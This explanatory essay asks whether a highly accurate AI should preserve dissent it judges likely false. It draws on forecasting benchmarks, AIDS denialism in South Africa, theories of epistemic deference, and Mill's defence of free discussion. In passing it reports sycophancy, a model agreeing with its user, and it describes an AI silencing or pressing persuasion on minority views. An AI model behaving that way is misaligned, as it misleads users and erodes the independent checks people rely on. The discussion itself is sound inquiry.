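# Whether a highly accurate AI should preserve dissent it believes to be false

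## What it would mean for an AI to preserve dissent

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions for very many people can change what a whole society believes. If it is right more often than they are, the people who adopt its answers will hold fewer false beliefs, but they will also disagree less, and fewer of them will be able to notice where the AI is wrong. What such a system should do about dissent is therefore controversial. Dissent, in this debate, means a view that people sincerely hold and defend against what the AI or most people believe.

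In an imaginary case, each person answers a certain set of disputed yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and an AI does so 95% of the time. One of the questions is whether smaller school classes raise pupils' earnings as adults. Most people say yes, and a minority says no. The AI gives the minority's view a credence of 0.05, meaning it thinks the view has a 5% chance of being true.

Across this class of questions, an average of 300 people in every 1,000 hold the wrong answer. If all 1,000 took the AI's answers instead, the average would fall to 50. But everyone would be right on 95 questions in 100 and wrong on the other five, with nobody left to object to those errors.

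### Six policies

The AI's credence in the minority's view is 0.05 whatever it does next. Its possible policies form a ladder, from suppressing the view to actively supporting the people who hold it:

1. Silence the minority. An AI that moderates a forum or ranks search results removes or buries posts that deny the effect of class size.
2. Persuade it away. The AI brings the subject up unasked, picks the arguments most likely to move each listener, and comes back to it until the listener gives in.
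3. State a view with reasons when asked. The AI answers that smaller classes probably do raise earnings, puts the probability at 95%, explains the evidence and leaves it there.
4. Withhold the view. The AI describes the dispute and declines to say which side is likelier to be right.
5. Present the minority's best case. The AI gives the strongest argument against the effect, as a well-informed sceptic would put it, with or without its own estimate.
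6. Sustain the dissenters and their institutions. The AI helps sceptics find data and write papers, sends readers to their journals, or recommends that expert panels keep a seat for them.

Silencing dissenters and persuading them out of their views are both deliberate ways to reduce dissent. Almost nobody in the debate defends silencing, which John Stuart Mill attacked in *On Liberty* (1859). Persuasion is easier to defend because it leaves people free to answer back. But it is still steering, which means acting to move people's beliefs toward a chosen view, as opposed to answering when asked.

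Presenting the best case and sustaining the dissenters both count as preserving dissent in the full sense, because the AI helps the view keep informed defenders. But sustaining the dissenters can itself become a form of steering, because an AI that worked to keep the sceptics sceptical would be moving people toward a belief it rates as 95% likely to be false. Withholding preserves dissent only weakly. It puts no pressure on the minority, but it doesn't help a view that is dying out for other reasons.

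Stating a view when asked is harder to classify. The AI is not trying to make the minority disappear, and a sceptic who hears its reasons can reject them. But many listeners may defer, believing the answer because they trust its source. Many honest answers, each to a separate person, could then shrink the minority about as much as a campaign would. Whether this happens is an empirical question. An AI can also combine the policies by stating its 95% confidence and giving the sceptics' best argument in the same reply.

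### Accuracy, credence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of questions of a given kind that a judge gets right. Calibration is how closely a judge's credence in claims matches the share of them that are true. If a calibrated AI has a credence of 0.95 in each of 1,000 claims, about 950 are true and about 50 are false. The AI cannot tell which 50 are false, because if it could, it would already have lowered its credence in them. If a different minority denied each claim, about 50 of the 1,000 minorities would be right.

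The figure of 50 is an average. If the errors are independent, about 95% of batches would contain between 36 and 64 false claims. If many of the claims rest on the same faulty data or method, the count in a single batch could be far above or below 50.

High accuracy and good calibration don't always occur together. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but no more accurate than anyone else in the running case. An AI that is right 95% of the time and always claims to be 99% sure is accurate but overconfident. A user would expect 10 errors in 1,000 answers and get 50. The difference is large for a dissenter, who would seem to have a one in a hundred chance of being right when the real chance is one in twenty.

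An AI with high overall accuracy can also be much less accurate on the questions that people dispute. Suppose that people dispute 200 of the 1,000 claims, and that 40 of those are false, along with 10 of the 800 undisputed claims. The total is still 50 false claims, but the AI is right on almost 99% of the undisputed claims and only 80% of the disputed ones. The running case assumes 95% accuracy on the disputed questions, which a high overall score would not be enough to justify.

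Researchers measure calibration by grouping past forecasts by the probability given and counting how often the events occurred. Large crowds do fairly well on this test. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, in which collective forecasts generally matched the rates of events, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Language models have a weaker record. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most did worse than a forecaster who always gave the base rate, the general frequency of such events. Forecasting systems have improved a great deal since then, so the result is only weak evidence about the models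 of late 2026.

### Questions with and without a check

Counting errors requires a decisive way to check answers, which only some disputed questions have. A computer program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, even if an AI wrote it, and a forecast that a law will pass by June can be checked in June. Checks like these let dissenters show that they are right, or leave them with little to argue if they are wrong.

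Other questions are empirical, but the evidence settles them late or never. To learn how class size affects earnings, for example, researchers would have to follow pupils for decades, and they could never observe the same child growing up in both a small class and a large one. Much of what governments want to know is like this. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes two versions of such questions. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a bad economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A causal forecast estimates what the win itself would cause. The two can differ because a bad economy in 2026 might both help the Democrats win and persist into 2027.

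Nobody can rerun an election to check a causal forecast. As a substitute, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are having AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the whole spread of outcomes. This would show whether a system can tell causal forecasts from conditional ones. Researchers would still be partly guessing how far skill in a game carries over to economies and schools.

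There is no agreed test for the right answer to a moral question, such as whether people may eat animals or how much the living owe to people who will be born in two centuries. An AI might hold a credence of 0.95 in a moral claim, but nobody could count how many such claims turned out to be true, so "95% accurate" has no agreed meaning for moral claims. Many public disputes mix fact and value. Even if an AI were right that small classes raise students' later earnings, the school board would still have to decide whether higher earnings matter more than whatever else the money could buy.

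### How accurate AI is in late 2026

Some of the widest gaps between AI and trained people are in medicine. In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a test of a Microsoft system that diagnoses patients step by step, starting with little information and choosing what to ask and which tests to order. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could look things up. On 325 emergency department records, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

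Both comparisons somewhat overstate the AI's advantage. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) notes that the published cases were highly unusual and confusing. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) adds that the exercise was a simulation and that the doctors were not specialists working together, as they might on a hard case. The gap was narrower in an emergency room study described in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Working from medical profiles and patient histories, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

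Forecasting allows AI to be compared with the best human judges. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used the name "superforecasters" for a small group of people skilled at predicting political and economic events. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores them and AI systems on the same scale. The economist Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8 on average. General language models without special tuning, the kind of AI that most people consult, score a little over 61, still slightly below ordinary people.

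The scale runs from 0 to 100. According to Epoch AI, 100 is perfect, 50 is an uninformed guess, and scores are adjusted for how hard the questions are. Without that adjustment, the score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A calibrated forecaster who gives every claim the same probability p has an expected B of p(1 − p).

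This lets us roughly translate the scores into the terms of the running case. Calibrated credences of 0.70 would score about 54, and those of 0.95 about 78. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a constant credence of 0.89. So on questions as hard as these, the imaginary AI would beat the best forecasters of either kind by more than superforecasters beat ordinary people.

The evidence that the best AI systems now match superforecasters is disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and face new questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters'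 predictions, but the institute had listed the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new human round for the autumn.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price along with the question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found that none of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, beat that price after correcting for the number of tests. A high score on those questions may therefore show little more than a willingness to stay close to the crowd's estimate.

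Contests in which people and machines forecast in the same season avoid the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series of them. Its spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, all about events due within months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in the following round a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individual skill still matters, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus competition in August. He works with a company that makes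 one of those agents.

On short-run questions about public events, the best AI forecasters are thus about as good as the best people. There is less evidence on the kinds of forecasts the checks involve. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary forecasts, and the experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. No study has yet measured how well AI systems forecast causes.

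Human and AI forecasters have both predicted AI progress badly. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. That miss alone proves nothing about calibration, since about one in twenty claims given a 5% chance should come true. Stronger evidence is that, by Alexander's account, forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, although some experts deny that there is any special problem. Where errors lean one way like this, a minority view given a 5% chance has a better than 5% chance of being right, but nobody can tell in advance how much better.

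## The case for letting the accurate view prevail

The simplest position is that an AI should do nothing to preserve a view it rates as 95% likely to be false. The AI says what it thinks and why, and if the minority then shrinks to nothing, fewer people are wrong. A bolder version would also let the AI persuade people who haven't asked for its view. The argument for both versions starts from the harm that false beliefs do.

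### What false beliefs can cost

South Africa's delay in treating HIV is one of the best-documented cases. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki was under pressure to supply AZT, a drug that makes a mother with HIV less likely to pass it to her baby. He announced that AZT was toxic and that the government would not provide it, and then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. That cast doubt on every antiretroviral drug, because they all target HIV. Scientists had accepted HIV as the cause since the 1980s, and regulators around the world had approved AZT. The government still restricted the use of nevirapine, another drug that protects babies, although it was offered free. In 2002 it obstructed a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal from the Global Fund, an international body that pays for AIDS treatment. The health minister promoted lemon juice, beetroot and garlic as remedies.

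Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated how many people died as a result. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they subtracted the share of patients the country treated from the share it could feasibly have treated, and multiplied the difference by the number of AIDS deaths. In 2005, for example, about 320,000 people died of AIDS. Treatment reached 23% of those who needed it and could, on the study's assumptions, have reached 50%. The 27-point gap gives 86,400 deaths for that year, and the six-year total is 334,300. At an average of 6.7 extra years of life per treated patient, about 2.2 million years of life were lost. They also estimated that about 35,000 babies caught HIV because the country had no adequate programme to protect them, and that these infections caused the loss of another 1.6 million years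 of life.

The estimated death toll depends heavily on how much treatment was feasible. If the country could have reached only 40% of patients by 2005, the figure falls to 226,800. If it could have reached 70%, about what neighbouring Namibia achieved, the figure rises to 503,300. According to AIDSTruth, a website opposed to AIDS denialism, the researcher Nicoli Nattrass made a separate estimate based on the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy. She calculated that if all of South Africa had supplied the drugs at the province's rate, 343,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2007, and 171,000 fewer would have caught the virus.

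Mbeki's AIDS denialism can support either side of the argument, because the people who held the false belief were running the country. But they got it from dissenters. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* traces Mbeki's interest to a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training, who had drawn on the claims of American denialists. The best known of those denialists, the biologist Peter Duesberg, sat on Mbeki's advisory panel, as the commentary *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* notes. More than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. The government dismissed it, according to *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker* (2025). If Duesberg had persuaded nobody, the policy would have lost its apparent scientific support.

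But within South Africa, the people who were right were dissenting from their own government. They included Western Cape officials and the Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group that sued the health minister over nevirapine and won. A system that helped the official view prevail would have led to more deaths. The case therefore supports spreading accurate views but gives little support for reducing dissent in general. It also shows the limits of accurate information, since Mbeki knew the scientific consensus and rejected it. An AI that gave him the same answer would have helped only if he had trusted it more than he trusted the scientists.

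### Why a person might simply defer

Most false beliefs are not deadly, but a person who wants to be right still seems to have good reason to defer to a better judge. The strongest version of this idea is preemption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons rather than be added to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended it for human authorities in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2015) summarises her account as saying that someone who realises that an authority believes a claim should believe it too, and that the authority's belief should replace all of that person's earlier reasons for or against the claim.

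In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) extends the idea to machines. Lange calls an AI an artificial epistemic authority if it is in a much better position than its users to know about some subject and can help them learn about it. "AI preemptionism" is the view that users should believe such a system's answers and set their own reasons aside. Lange ultimately rejects this view, but first gives it a strong defence. Some single-purpose systems don't tire, lack the usual human biases and can improve faster than a person can train. The main argument is that if a source has a reliably better track record than you, any compromise between its answers and yours will lower your accuracy.

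The running case shows how the argument works. A person is right on 70% of the disputed questions and the AI on 95%. If their errors are independent, 1,000 questions divide up as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 665 | 35 |
| Person wrong | 285 | 15 |

The person and the AI agree on 680 questions, so deferring makes no difference there. They disagree on the other 320, and since these are yes-or-no questions, exactly one of the two is right each time. The AI is right on 285 of them, or 89%. Always siding with the AI therefore gives 950 right answers, compared with 700 for never doing so. Tossing a coin at every disagreement gives an average of 825, and keeping one's own answer in a randomly chosen fifth of disagreements gives an average of 900.

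People resist when they think the AI has missed something, and they may be better than chance at noticing when it has. Suppose a person holds out in 20 of the 35 cases in which they are right and in 57 of the 285 in which they are wrong. They are almost three times as likely to resist when they are right, but they end up with 913 correct answers instead of the 950 they would get by always deferring to the AI. To gain anything by resisting, they would have to be more than eight times as likely to resist when right as when wrong, because they are wrong in about eight times as many cases.

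Preemption does less well if the aim is an accurate credence and not just a correct yes or no. When the person and the AI agree, their shared answer is right 98% of the time (665 out of 680). When they disagree, the AI's answer is right 89% of the time. A person who preempts has a credence of 0.95 in both cases, which ignores the information in their own judgement. The loss is small, though, and it disappears if the AI has already taken into account everything the person knows, because adding the person's reasons to the AI's answer would then count the same evidence twice.

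### Objections to preemption

Philosophers raised several objections to preemption before anyone applied it to AI, and Lange argues that AI strengthens them. Authorities are fallible, and a layperson sometimes knows something relevant that the authority has overlooked. A teacher might know that her town gave its small classes to its least experienced staff, a fact that appears in no data set. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already accounted for such facts, and because its reasoning is opaque, they can't easily check.

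Preemption can also entrench people in a bad community. Someone who trusts a corrupt authority, and lets its word replace all other reasons, has no way to discover the corruption. A South African in 2000 who treated Mbeki's advisers as authorities on AIDS would have had to set aside what their own doctor said. Lange thinks AI could make the problem harder to notice, because algorithms can also select what the user reads, including whether they see evidence that might expose the error.

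People often recognise a failing human expert by contradictions, slips of logic or breaches of the field's standards. Lange argues that AI systems lack these signs and show no hesitation or self-doubt. This describes a program that labels X-rays fairly well, but it fits the chatbots of late 2026 less well, since they give reasons and can state a probability for an answer. Even so, a chatbot can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and its stated probability is useful only if it is well calibrated.

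Another objection is that preemption can leave people without reasons of their own for what they believe. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without learning which features of the scan led to it has given up her own medical reasons and received none in return. Jäger finds the same problem even when the two parties agree. An economist who has worked through the research on class size might conclude that smaller classes raise earnings, then learn that a highly accurate AI agrees. Under preemption, she would replace her reasons with the fact that the AI agrees, and so understand the subject less well, even though the agreement is evidence that her judgement was sound. The table gives a similar result, since her credence should rise when the AI agrees with her, but preemption doesn't let her own work contribute to it.

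Jäger's alternative is a "Socratic" authority, which helps people understand the subject better by helping them see how much weight each of their own considerations deserves. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further, arguing that an AI cannot be an expert, however accurate its predictions, because expertise requires understanding. Only a person who uses the AI skilfully can qualify, as one half of a human-AI hybrid.

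These arguments from understanding don't refute the argument from track records, which is about getting correct answers. A sailor who overrules a barometer on a hunch will be wrong about the weather more often, even though the barometer has no understanding of it. A defender of preemption could also tell the economist to keep her reasons in mind for teaching and research but stop using them to decide what to believe. The objections do show that people want more from an authority than correct answers.

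### Counting the AI as one reason among others

Lange's own proposal is a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is a weighty reason that the user adds to the reasons they already have. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same kind of mistake.
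- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI may plausibly not have considered.

In all other cases, the user defers. For ordinary questions the advice is close to preemption, and the two views differ mainly over the exceptions. Some exceptions are easy to justify with the figures from the running example. If a second AI is also right 95% of the time, makes its errors independently and gives the opposite answer, the two answers cancel out, and the user's own judgement, which is right 70% of the time, becomes the best guide available.

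The exception for overlooked reasons is the hardest to apply well. Almost anyone with a favourite argument will suspect that the AI hasn't considered it, and the eight-to-one calculation shows how reliable that suspicion would have to be. Lange sensibly suggests testing it by giving the AI the reason and asking for a new assessment. The teacher could report that the small classes had the least experienced staff and see whether the AI lowers its estimate. If it does, the objection has improved the answer for her, and perhaps for other people if the developer learns of it.

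Lange also expects the total-evidence view to protect human skills, because doctors and engineers must stay engaged to watch for exceptions. But a doctor who finds that the AI is right in about nine disagreements out of ten might well stop watching. Lange requires sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and some way for users to detect trouble before people defer to an AI. Few systems met all these conditions in 2025, though some medical imaging tools came close. The diagnostic results of 2026 add evidence of accuracy but don't provide the continuing checks.

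### Language models and expert opinion

Preemption is advice for one person considering one answer. The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related case about whole societies in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. In passages quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, including its prejudices and conspiracy theories, and that language models are shifting it back. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to Williams's essay.

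AI companies have a commercial reason to make their chatbots accurate. They hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and a product that gave partisan or false answers would be worth less and could bring lawsuits. Williams also expects chatbots to be better advocates for expert opinion than the experts are. According to the news site Hvylya, he says they can answer each person's doubts from an enormous store of knowledge, never get tired, and don't talk down to people. A sceptic can also concede a point to a chatbot without losing face.

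Williams draws on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who divides media into those that push people's pictures of reality apart and those that pull them together. Matthews's *Pro-social media* puts the printing press and social media in the first group and current language models in the second. Different companies train their models on similar text, so the models tend to give similar answers, including some that their owners' admirers dislike. When users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, about a video in which an immigration agent shot a driver, Grok replied that she had not been trying to run him over, though many of Musk's followers believed that she had. Matthews calls the theory provisional and worries most about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which would push people's views apart again.

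American television news shows the harm convergence can do. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts. The networks relied on official sources and treated views outside a narrow range as suspect. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later, Matthews writes, Smith could say the same things without trouble. Viewers shared a picture of the world, but for a time it left out a view that most Americans now think was right.

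According to Hvylya, Williams admits that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models "might reduce epistemic diversity". He calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of the models. He predicts an effect "at the margin", and he thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do much more to weaken right-wing populism than any change in the media.

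Critics doubt that the effect will last, or that it exists. Roper objects that a few companies own the models and have no interest in challenging the powerful, and that the models absorb popular prejudices from their training data. The psychologists Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, call the optimistic argument "seductive" and predict the opposite. Experiments on AI and opinion can help to settle this dispute. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, argues that AI will weaken the authority of experts. His main example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and treated his status as enough to answer critics. Page and Williams could both be right, since public opinion might move closer to what experts as a group believe while each expert finds it harder to win an argument on reputation alone.

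Even if Williams is right about the direction, moving toward expert opinion is only as reliable as the experts. On AIDS, they were right to disagree with the president. But the AI in the running case is supposed to be more accurate than people, perhaps including specialists, and on some questions it would disagree with them. It would then be a dissenter itself, and people following a rule that favoured expert consensus would ignore it. Williams's argument therefore supports letting the accurate view prevail only where the experts hold that view.

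### The dogmatism paradox

A sufficiently confident AI might seem entitled to stop listening to dissenters altogether. There is a well-known argument for this conclusion, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman published in *Thought* (1973) and credited to Saul Kripke. Applied to the question of class size, it runs:

1. I know that smaller classes raise pupils' later earnings.
2. If they do, any evidence that they don't is misleading, because it points away from the truth.
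3. So I know that any such evidence is misleading.
4. I should ignore evidence that I know to be misleading.
5. So I should ignore all evidence against my view, whatever it turns out to be.

Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox because each step looks harmless but the conclusion is absurd. Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. I may know today that smaller classes raise earnings, but if a careful study finds no effect tomorrow, I may no longer know it. I would then no longer know that the study is misleading, so I would lose my reason for ignoring it.

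The argument fails even sooner for an AI with a credence of 0.95, because the AI isn't certain of the claim. Suppose researchers run a large new study of whether smaller classes raise earnings. The study has a 10% chance of finding no effect if they do, and an 80% chance if they don't. Across 1,000 claims that the AI holds at 0.95, studies like this would contradict about 95 of the 950 true ones and 40 of the 50 false ones. A contradicted claim is therefore still true in 95 cases out of 135, so the AI should lower its credence to about 0.70. A second independent study with the same result would lower it to about 0.23, and the AI should then side with the minority.

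Contrary evidence can lower any credence short of exactly 1, but it barely moves very high ones. An AI that was 99.999% sure that HIV causes AIDS would still be more than 99.99% sure after a contrary study of the same strength. It could reasonably spend little effort on each new denialist pamphlet, as doctors do. The case for letting the accurate view prevail is much stronger for claims like this than for the effect of class size, where two good studies would reverse the verdict. But somebody has to want to carry out those studies, and Mill's argument against assuming one's own infallibility bears on who would.

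### Harmful dissent in science

One can also argue, without claiming certainty, that some dissent should be discouraged because it gets in the way of finding the truth. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner made this case in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). They argued that climate scientists have had to answer almost endless unhelpful objections, which takes time from research. Hostile attacks have also made some scientists afraid to study certain topics or to state their conclusions as firmly as the evidence allows.

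Biddle and Leuschner proposed a test based on who bears the risk of error. Acting on a false claim about climate change would impose needless costs on industry, which they call a producer risk. Failing to act on a true one would harm the public, which is a public risk. Dissent from a scientific claim is harmful, on their account, if all of the following hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
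- The dissenting research breaks the established standards of the field.
- The research is set up to avoid producer risks at the expense of public ones.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann replied in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that none of the tests they examined, including this one, reliably identifies harmful dissent. Scientists disagree about the proper standards, and some valuable dissenters are right to challenge them. Reasonable people also weigh costs to industry against dangers to health differently, partly because their values differ. Bad motives are hard to prove, and an objection paid for by an oil company might still be correct. They also warned that a campaign against harmful dissent could frighten off useful critics and make the public trust scientists less.

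AIDS denialism was about as harmful as dissent can be, and the remedies the health minister promoted had never been through proper trials. But the parts of the test that concern producers and the public fit the case badly. No industry was obviously protecting itself by denying that HIV causes AIDS, and the denialists accused drug companies of putting profit first. This doesn't refute Biddle and Leuschner, who offered their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, but a moderator who relied on the test could have let the deadliest example through.

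An AI could apply parts of such a test better than people can. It could read every paper on a subject and report which ones used a faulty method or repeated a claim that others had already answered. But it would have no special standing to decide how much economic cost is worth accepting to avoid a danger. It also could not tell which 50 of the 1,000 minorities in the running case were right, so any filter strict enough to remove most bad dissent would probably remove some of those 50 too.

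An AI could also reduce the harm from dissent without filtering it. Much of the harm Biddle and Leuschner describe is time taken from scientists. An AI can easily answer the same objection 10,000 times, although the same technology makes new objections just as easy to write. Intimidation needs a different remedy. Universities and courts can punish threats against scientists without deciding whether the people who make them are right about the climate.

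## The case for dissent because the AI may be wrong

Silencing or wearing down all 1,000 minorities in the running case would mean losing about 50 true views along with 950 false ones. Mill based much of his defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* on losses of this kind. *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II* (Macleod, 2021) divides the argument of chapter 2 by whether the view people want to suppress is true, false or partly true. The AI's fallibility matters most if the view is true or partly true.

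### What a silenced view may contain

Mill points out that people who suppress a view as false are not infallible. If they refuse to hear it because they feel sure, they treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. Almost everyone admits to being fallible in general, but few take precautions against being wrong about a belief they hold firmly. People who distrust their own judgement tend to rely on their party, church or class instead, and an accident of birth usually decides which one. Mill says the causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking.

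Mill's most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the wisest and most humane ruler of his age. Marcus believed that shared religion held society together, saw that Christians openly wanted to dissolve that bond, and persecuted them out of a sense of duty. Mill concludes that nobody should punish opinions unless they claim to be wiser than Marcus. The example shows that even the best judge available can make a terrible mistake, but not how often this happens, because Mill deliberately chose a case where the judge was wrong.

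Mill thought it more common for two conflicting doctrines each to be partly true than for one to be true and the other false. His example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when educated Europeans admired almost everything about it. Mill believed that the admirers were closer to the truth overall, but that Rousseau saw truths they missed, such as the worth of a simple life. Even if the world is right, he wrote, "it is always probable that dissentients have something worth hearing".

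An AI's record on yes-or-no questions can hide its failure to notice important qualifications. Suppose that smaller classes raise earnings on average, but not in towns that staff the extra classrooms with new teachers. The AI would be marked correct for answering yes, even though the sceptics had noticed an exception that it missed. An AI that is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions could be missing a qualification like this on far more than 5% of them.

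### Stephen's objection

The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He objected that people who act on good evidence don't assume they are infallible, only that the evidence is good enough to act on. He added that a government can silence a statement without calling it false, as it did when libel law punished damaging truths.

The objection applies to the AI, which has a credence of 0.95 and so accepts that it may be wrong. If it buried every minority's posts, it would expect to bury some true views, so it would not be claiming infallibility, though this might still be a bad policy.

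Mill considered much the same objection in 1859. Governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, his imagined opponent says, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. Mill replies that people may presume a view is true because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but they may not assume it is true in order to stop anyone from refuting it. He argues that people are entitled to act on a view because others are free to contest it.

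This answer rests on an account of why anyone's judgement deserves trust. *Disagreement and Diversity*, a University of Notre Dame teaching essay on Mill, discusses why more reliable people should take the disagreement of less reliable people seriously. Mill's reply is that reliable people became reliable by listening to criticism, keeping whatever was fair in it and working out what was wrong with the rest. On this account, the AI's credence of 0.95 depends on sceptics who ran studies and found flaws in other people's, because the AI learned from the results. If the sceptics disappear, its next estimate will have less evidence and criticism to support it.

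The philosopher C. L. Ten, in a chapter reproduced by The Victorian Web, distinguishes two arguments that Mill treats as one. The "Avoidance of Mistake Argument" is that suppression may destroy a truth. The "Assumption of Infallibility Argument" is that fallible people cannot be rationally assured of a belief that nobody is allowed to dispute, even if the belief is true. High accuracy weakens the first argument, because fewer suppressed views will be true. It weakens the second much less, because that argument concerns how anyone knows that the accuracy is high.

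But Mill's answer doesn't fully cover records of accuracy that owe little to debate, such as a record of forecasting which laws will pass. He argues that people need discussion to show them how to interpret experience. This is convincing for class size, where researchers disagree about how to allow for the kinds of families whose children end up in small classes, but much less convincing for forecasts about laws.

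### Whether the argument reaches persuasion

Mill wrote that a man's own good is a good reason for "persuading him, or entreating him, but not for compelling him". He counted social penalties as compulsion, since people who can lose their living for an opinion learn to hide it. So under his rule an AI may not bury the sceptics' posts or expose the sceptics to public shame, but it may argue with them, even if it raises the subject unasked and wins every time. He also thought an open invitation to object was enough, since even if nobody takes it up, people have done the best that human reason allows.

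Mill's rule was against silencing dissent, but his reasons also apply when every dissenter has been persuaded. He wrote that human judgement can be relied on only when "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand", and that facts and arguments can't correct a mind unless someone presents them. If an AI persuaded every sceptic, people would still be legally free to object, but nobody would be collecting data for a new objection.

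Mill could also assume that there were many persuaders and that they disagreed with each other. A preacher who won over one parish faced a rival in the next. A single AI that advises most of a country has no such rival, and several AIs with similar training might not be rivals either.

Mill's argument gives the developers of an accurate AI a reason to care whether anyone still holds and tests the contrary view, though they would have to weigh that reason against the harm the view does. The argument supports presenting the minority's best case and helping sceptics find data, but it doesn't forbid the AI to persuade. It also gives no support to hiding the AI's own estimate, because an error is harder to expose if nobody has heard it.

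### A break-even sum

Stephen wanted this kind of weighing. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), he valued liberty as a means to the well-being of society and thought people should compare the advantages of freedom and compulsion case by case. Sidgwick, in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, was mostly unimpressed by the book but granted that Stephen had found the right arguments against Mill. Sidgwick thought Mill had tried to establish absolute practical rules by a utilitarian method that can't support them. Macleod reads Mill more charitably, taking chapter 2 to set out how discussion must work if it is to lead to knowledge, and to leave open how knowledge ranks against other goods, such as safety and privacy.

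A simple sum shows what the weighing involves. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy on some kind of question. If the AI is wrong, dissent exposes the error with probability *r*, and an error that nobody corrects causes a loss *L*. If the AI is right, dissent costs *c*, whether in money, time or lives. On average, dissent pays if

(1 − *a*)*rL* > *ac*.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*) gives the value that *rL* must exceed. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *r*, *L* and *c* for a real dispute. The last column assumes that an uncorrected error is 100 times as harmful as needless dissent.

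| Accuracy (*a*) | *rL* must exceed | *r* must exceed, if *L* = 100*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4*c* | 4% |
| 0.95 | 19*c* | 19% |
| 0.99 | 99*c* | 99% |
| 0.99999 | 99,999*c* | no value is high enough |

Dissent becomes steeply harder to justify as accuracy approaches 1. An increase from 95% to 99% makes it about five times harder. At 99.999%, a reasonable credence for the claim that HIV causes AIDS, dissent would be justified only if *L* were enormous.

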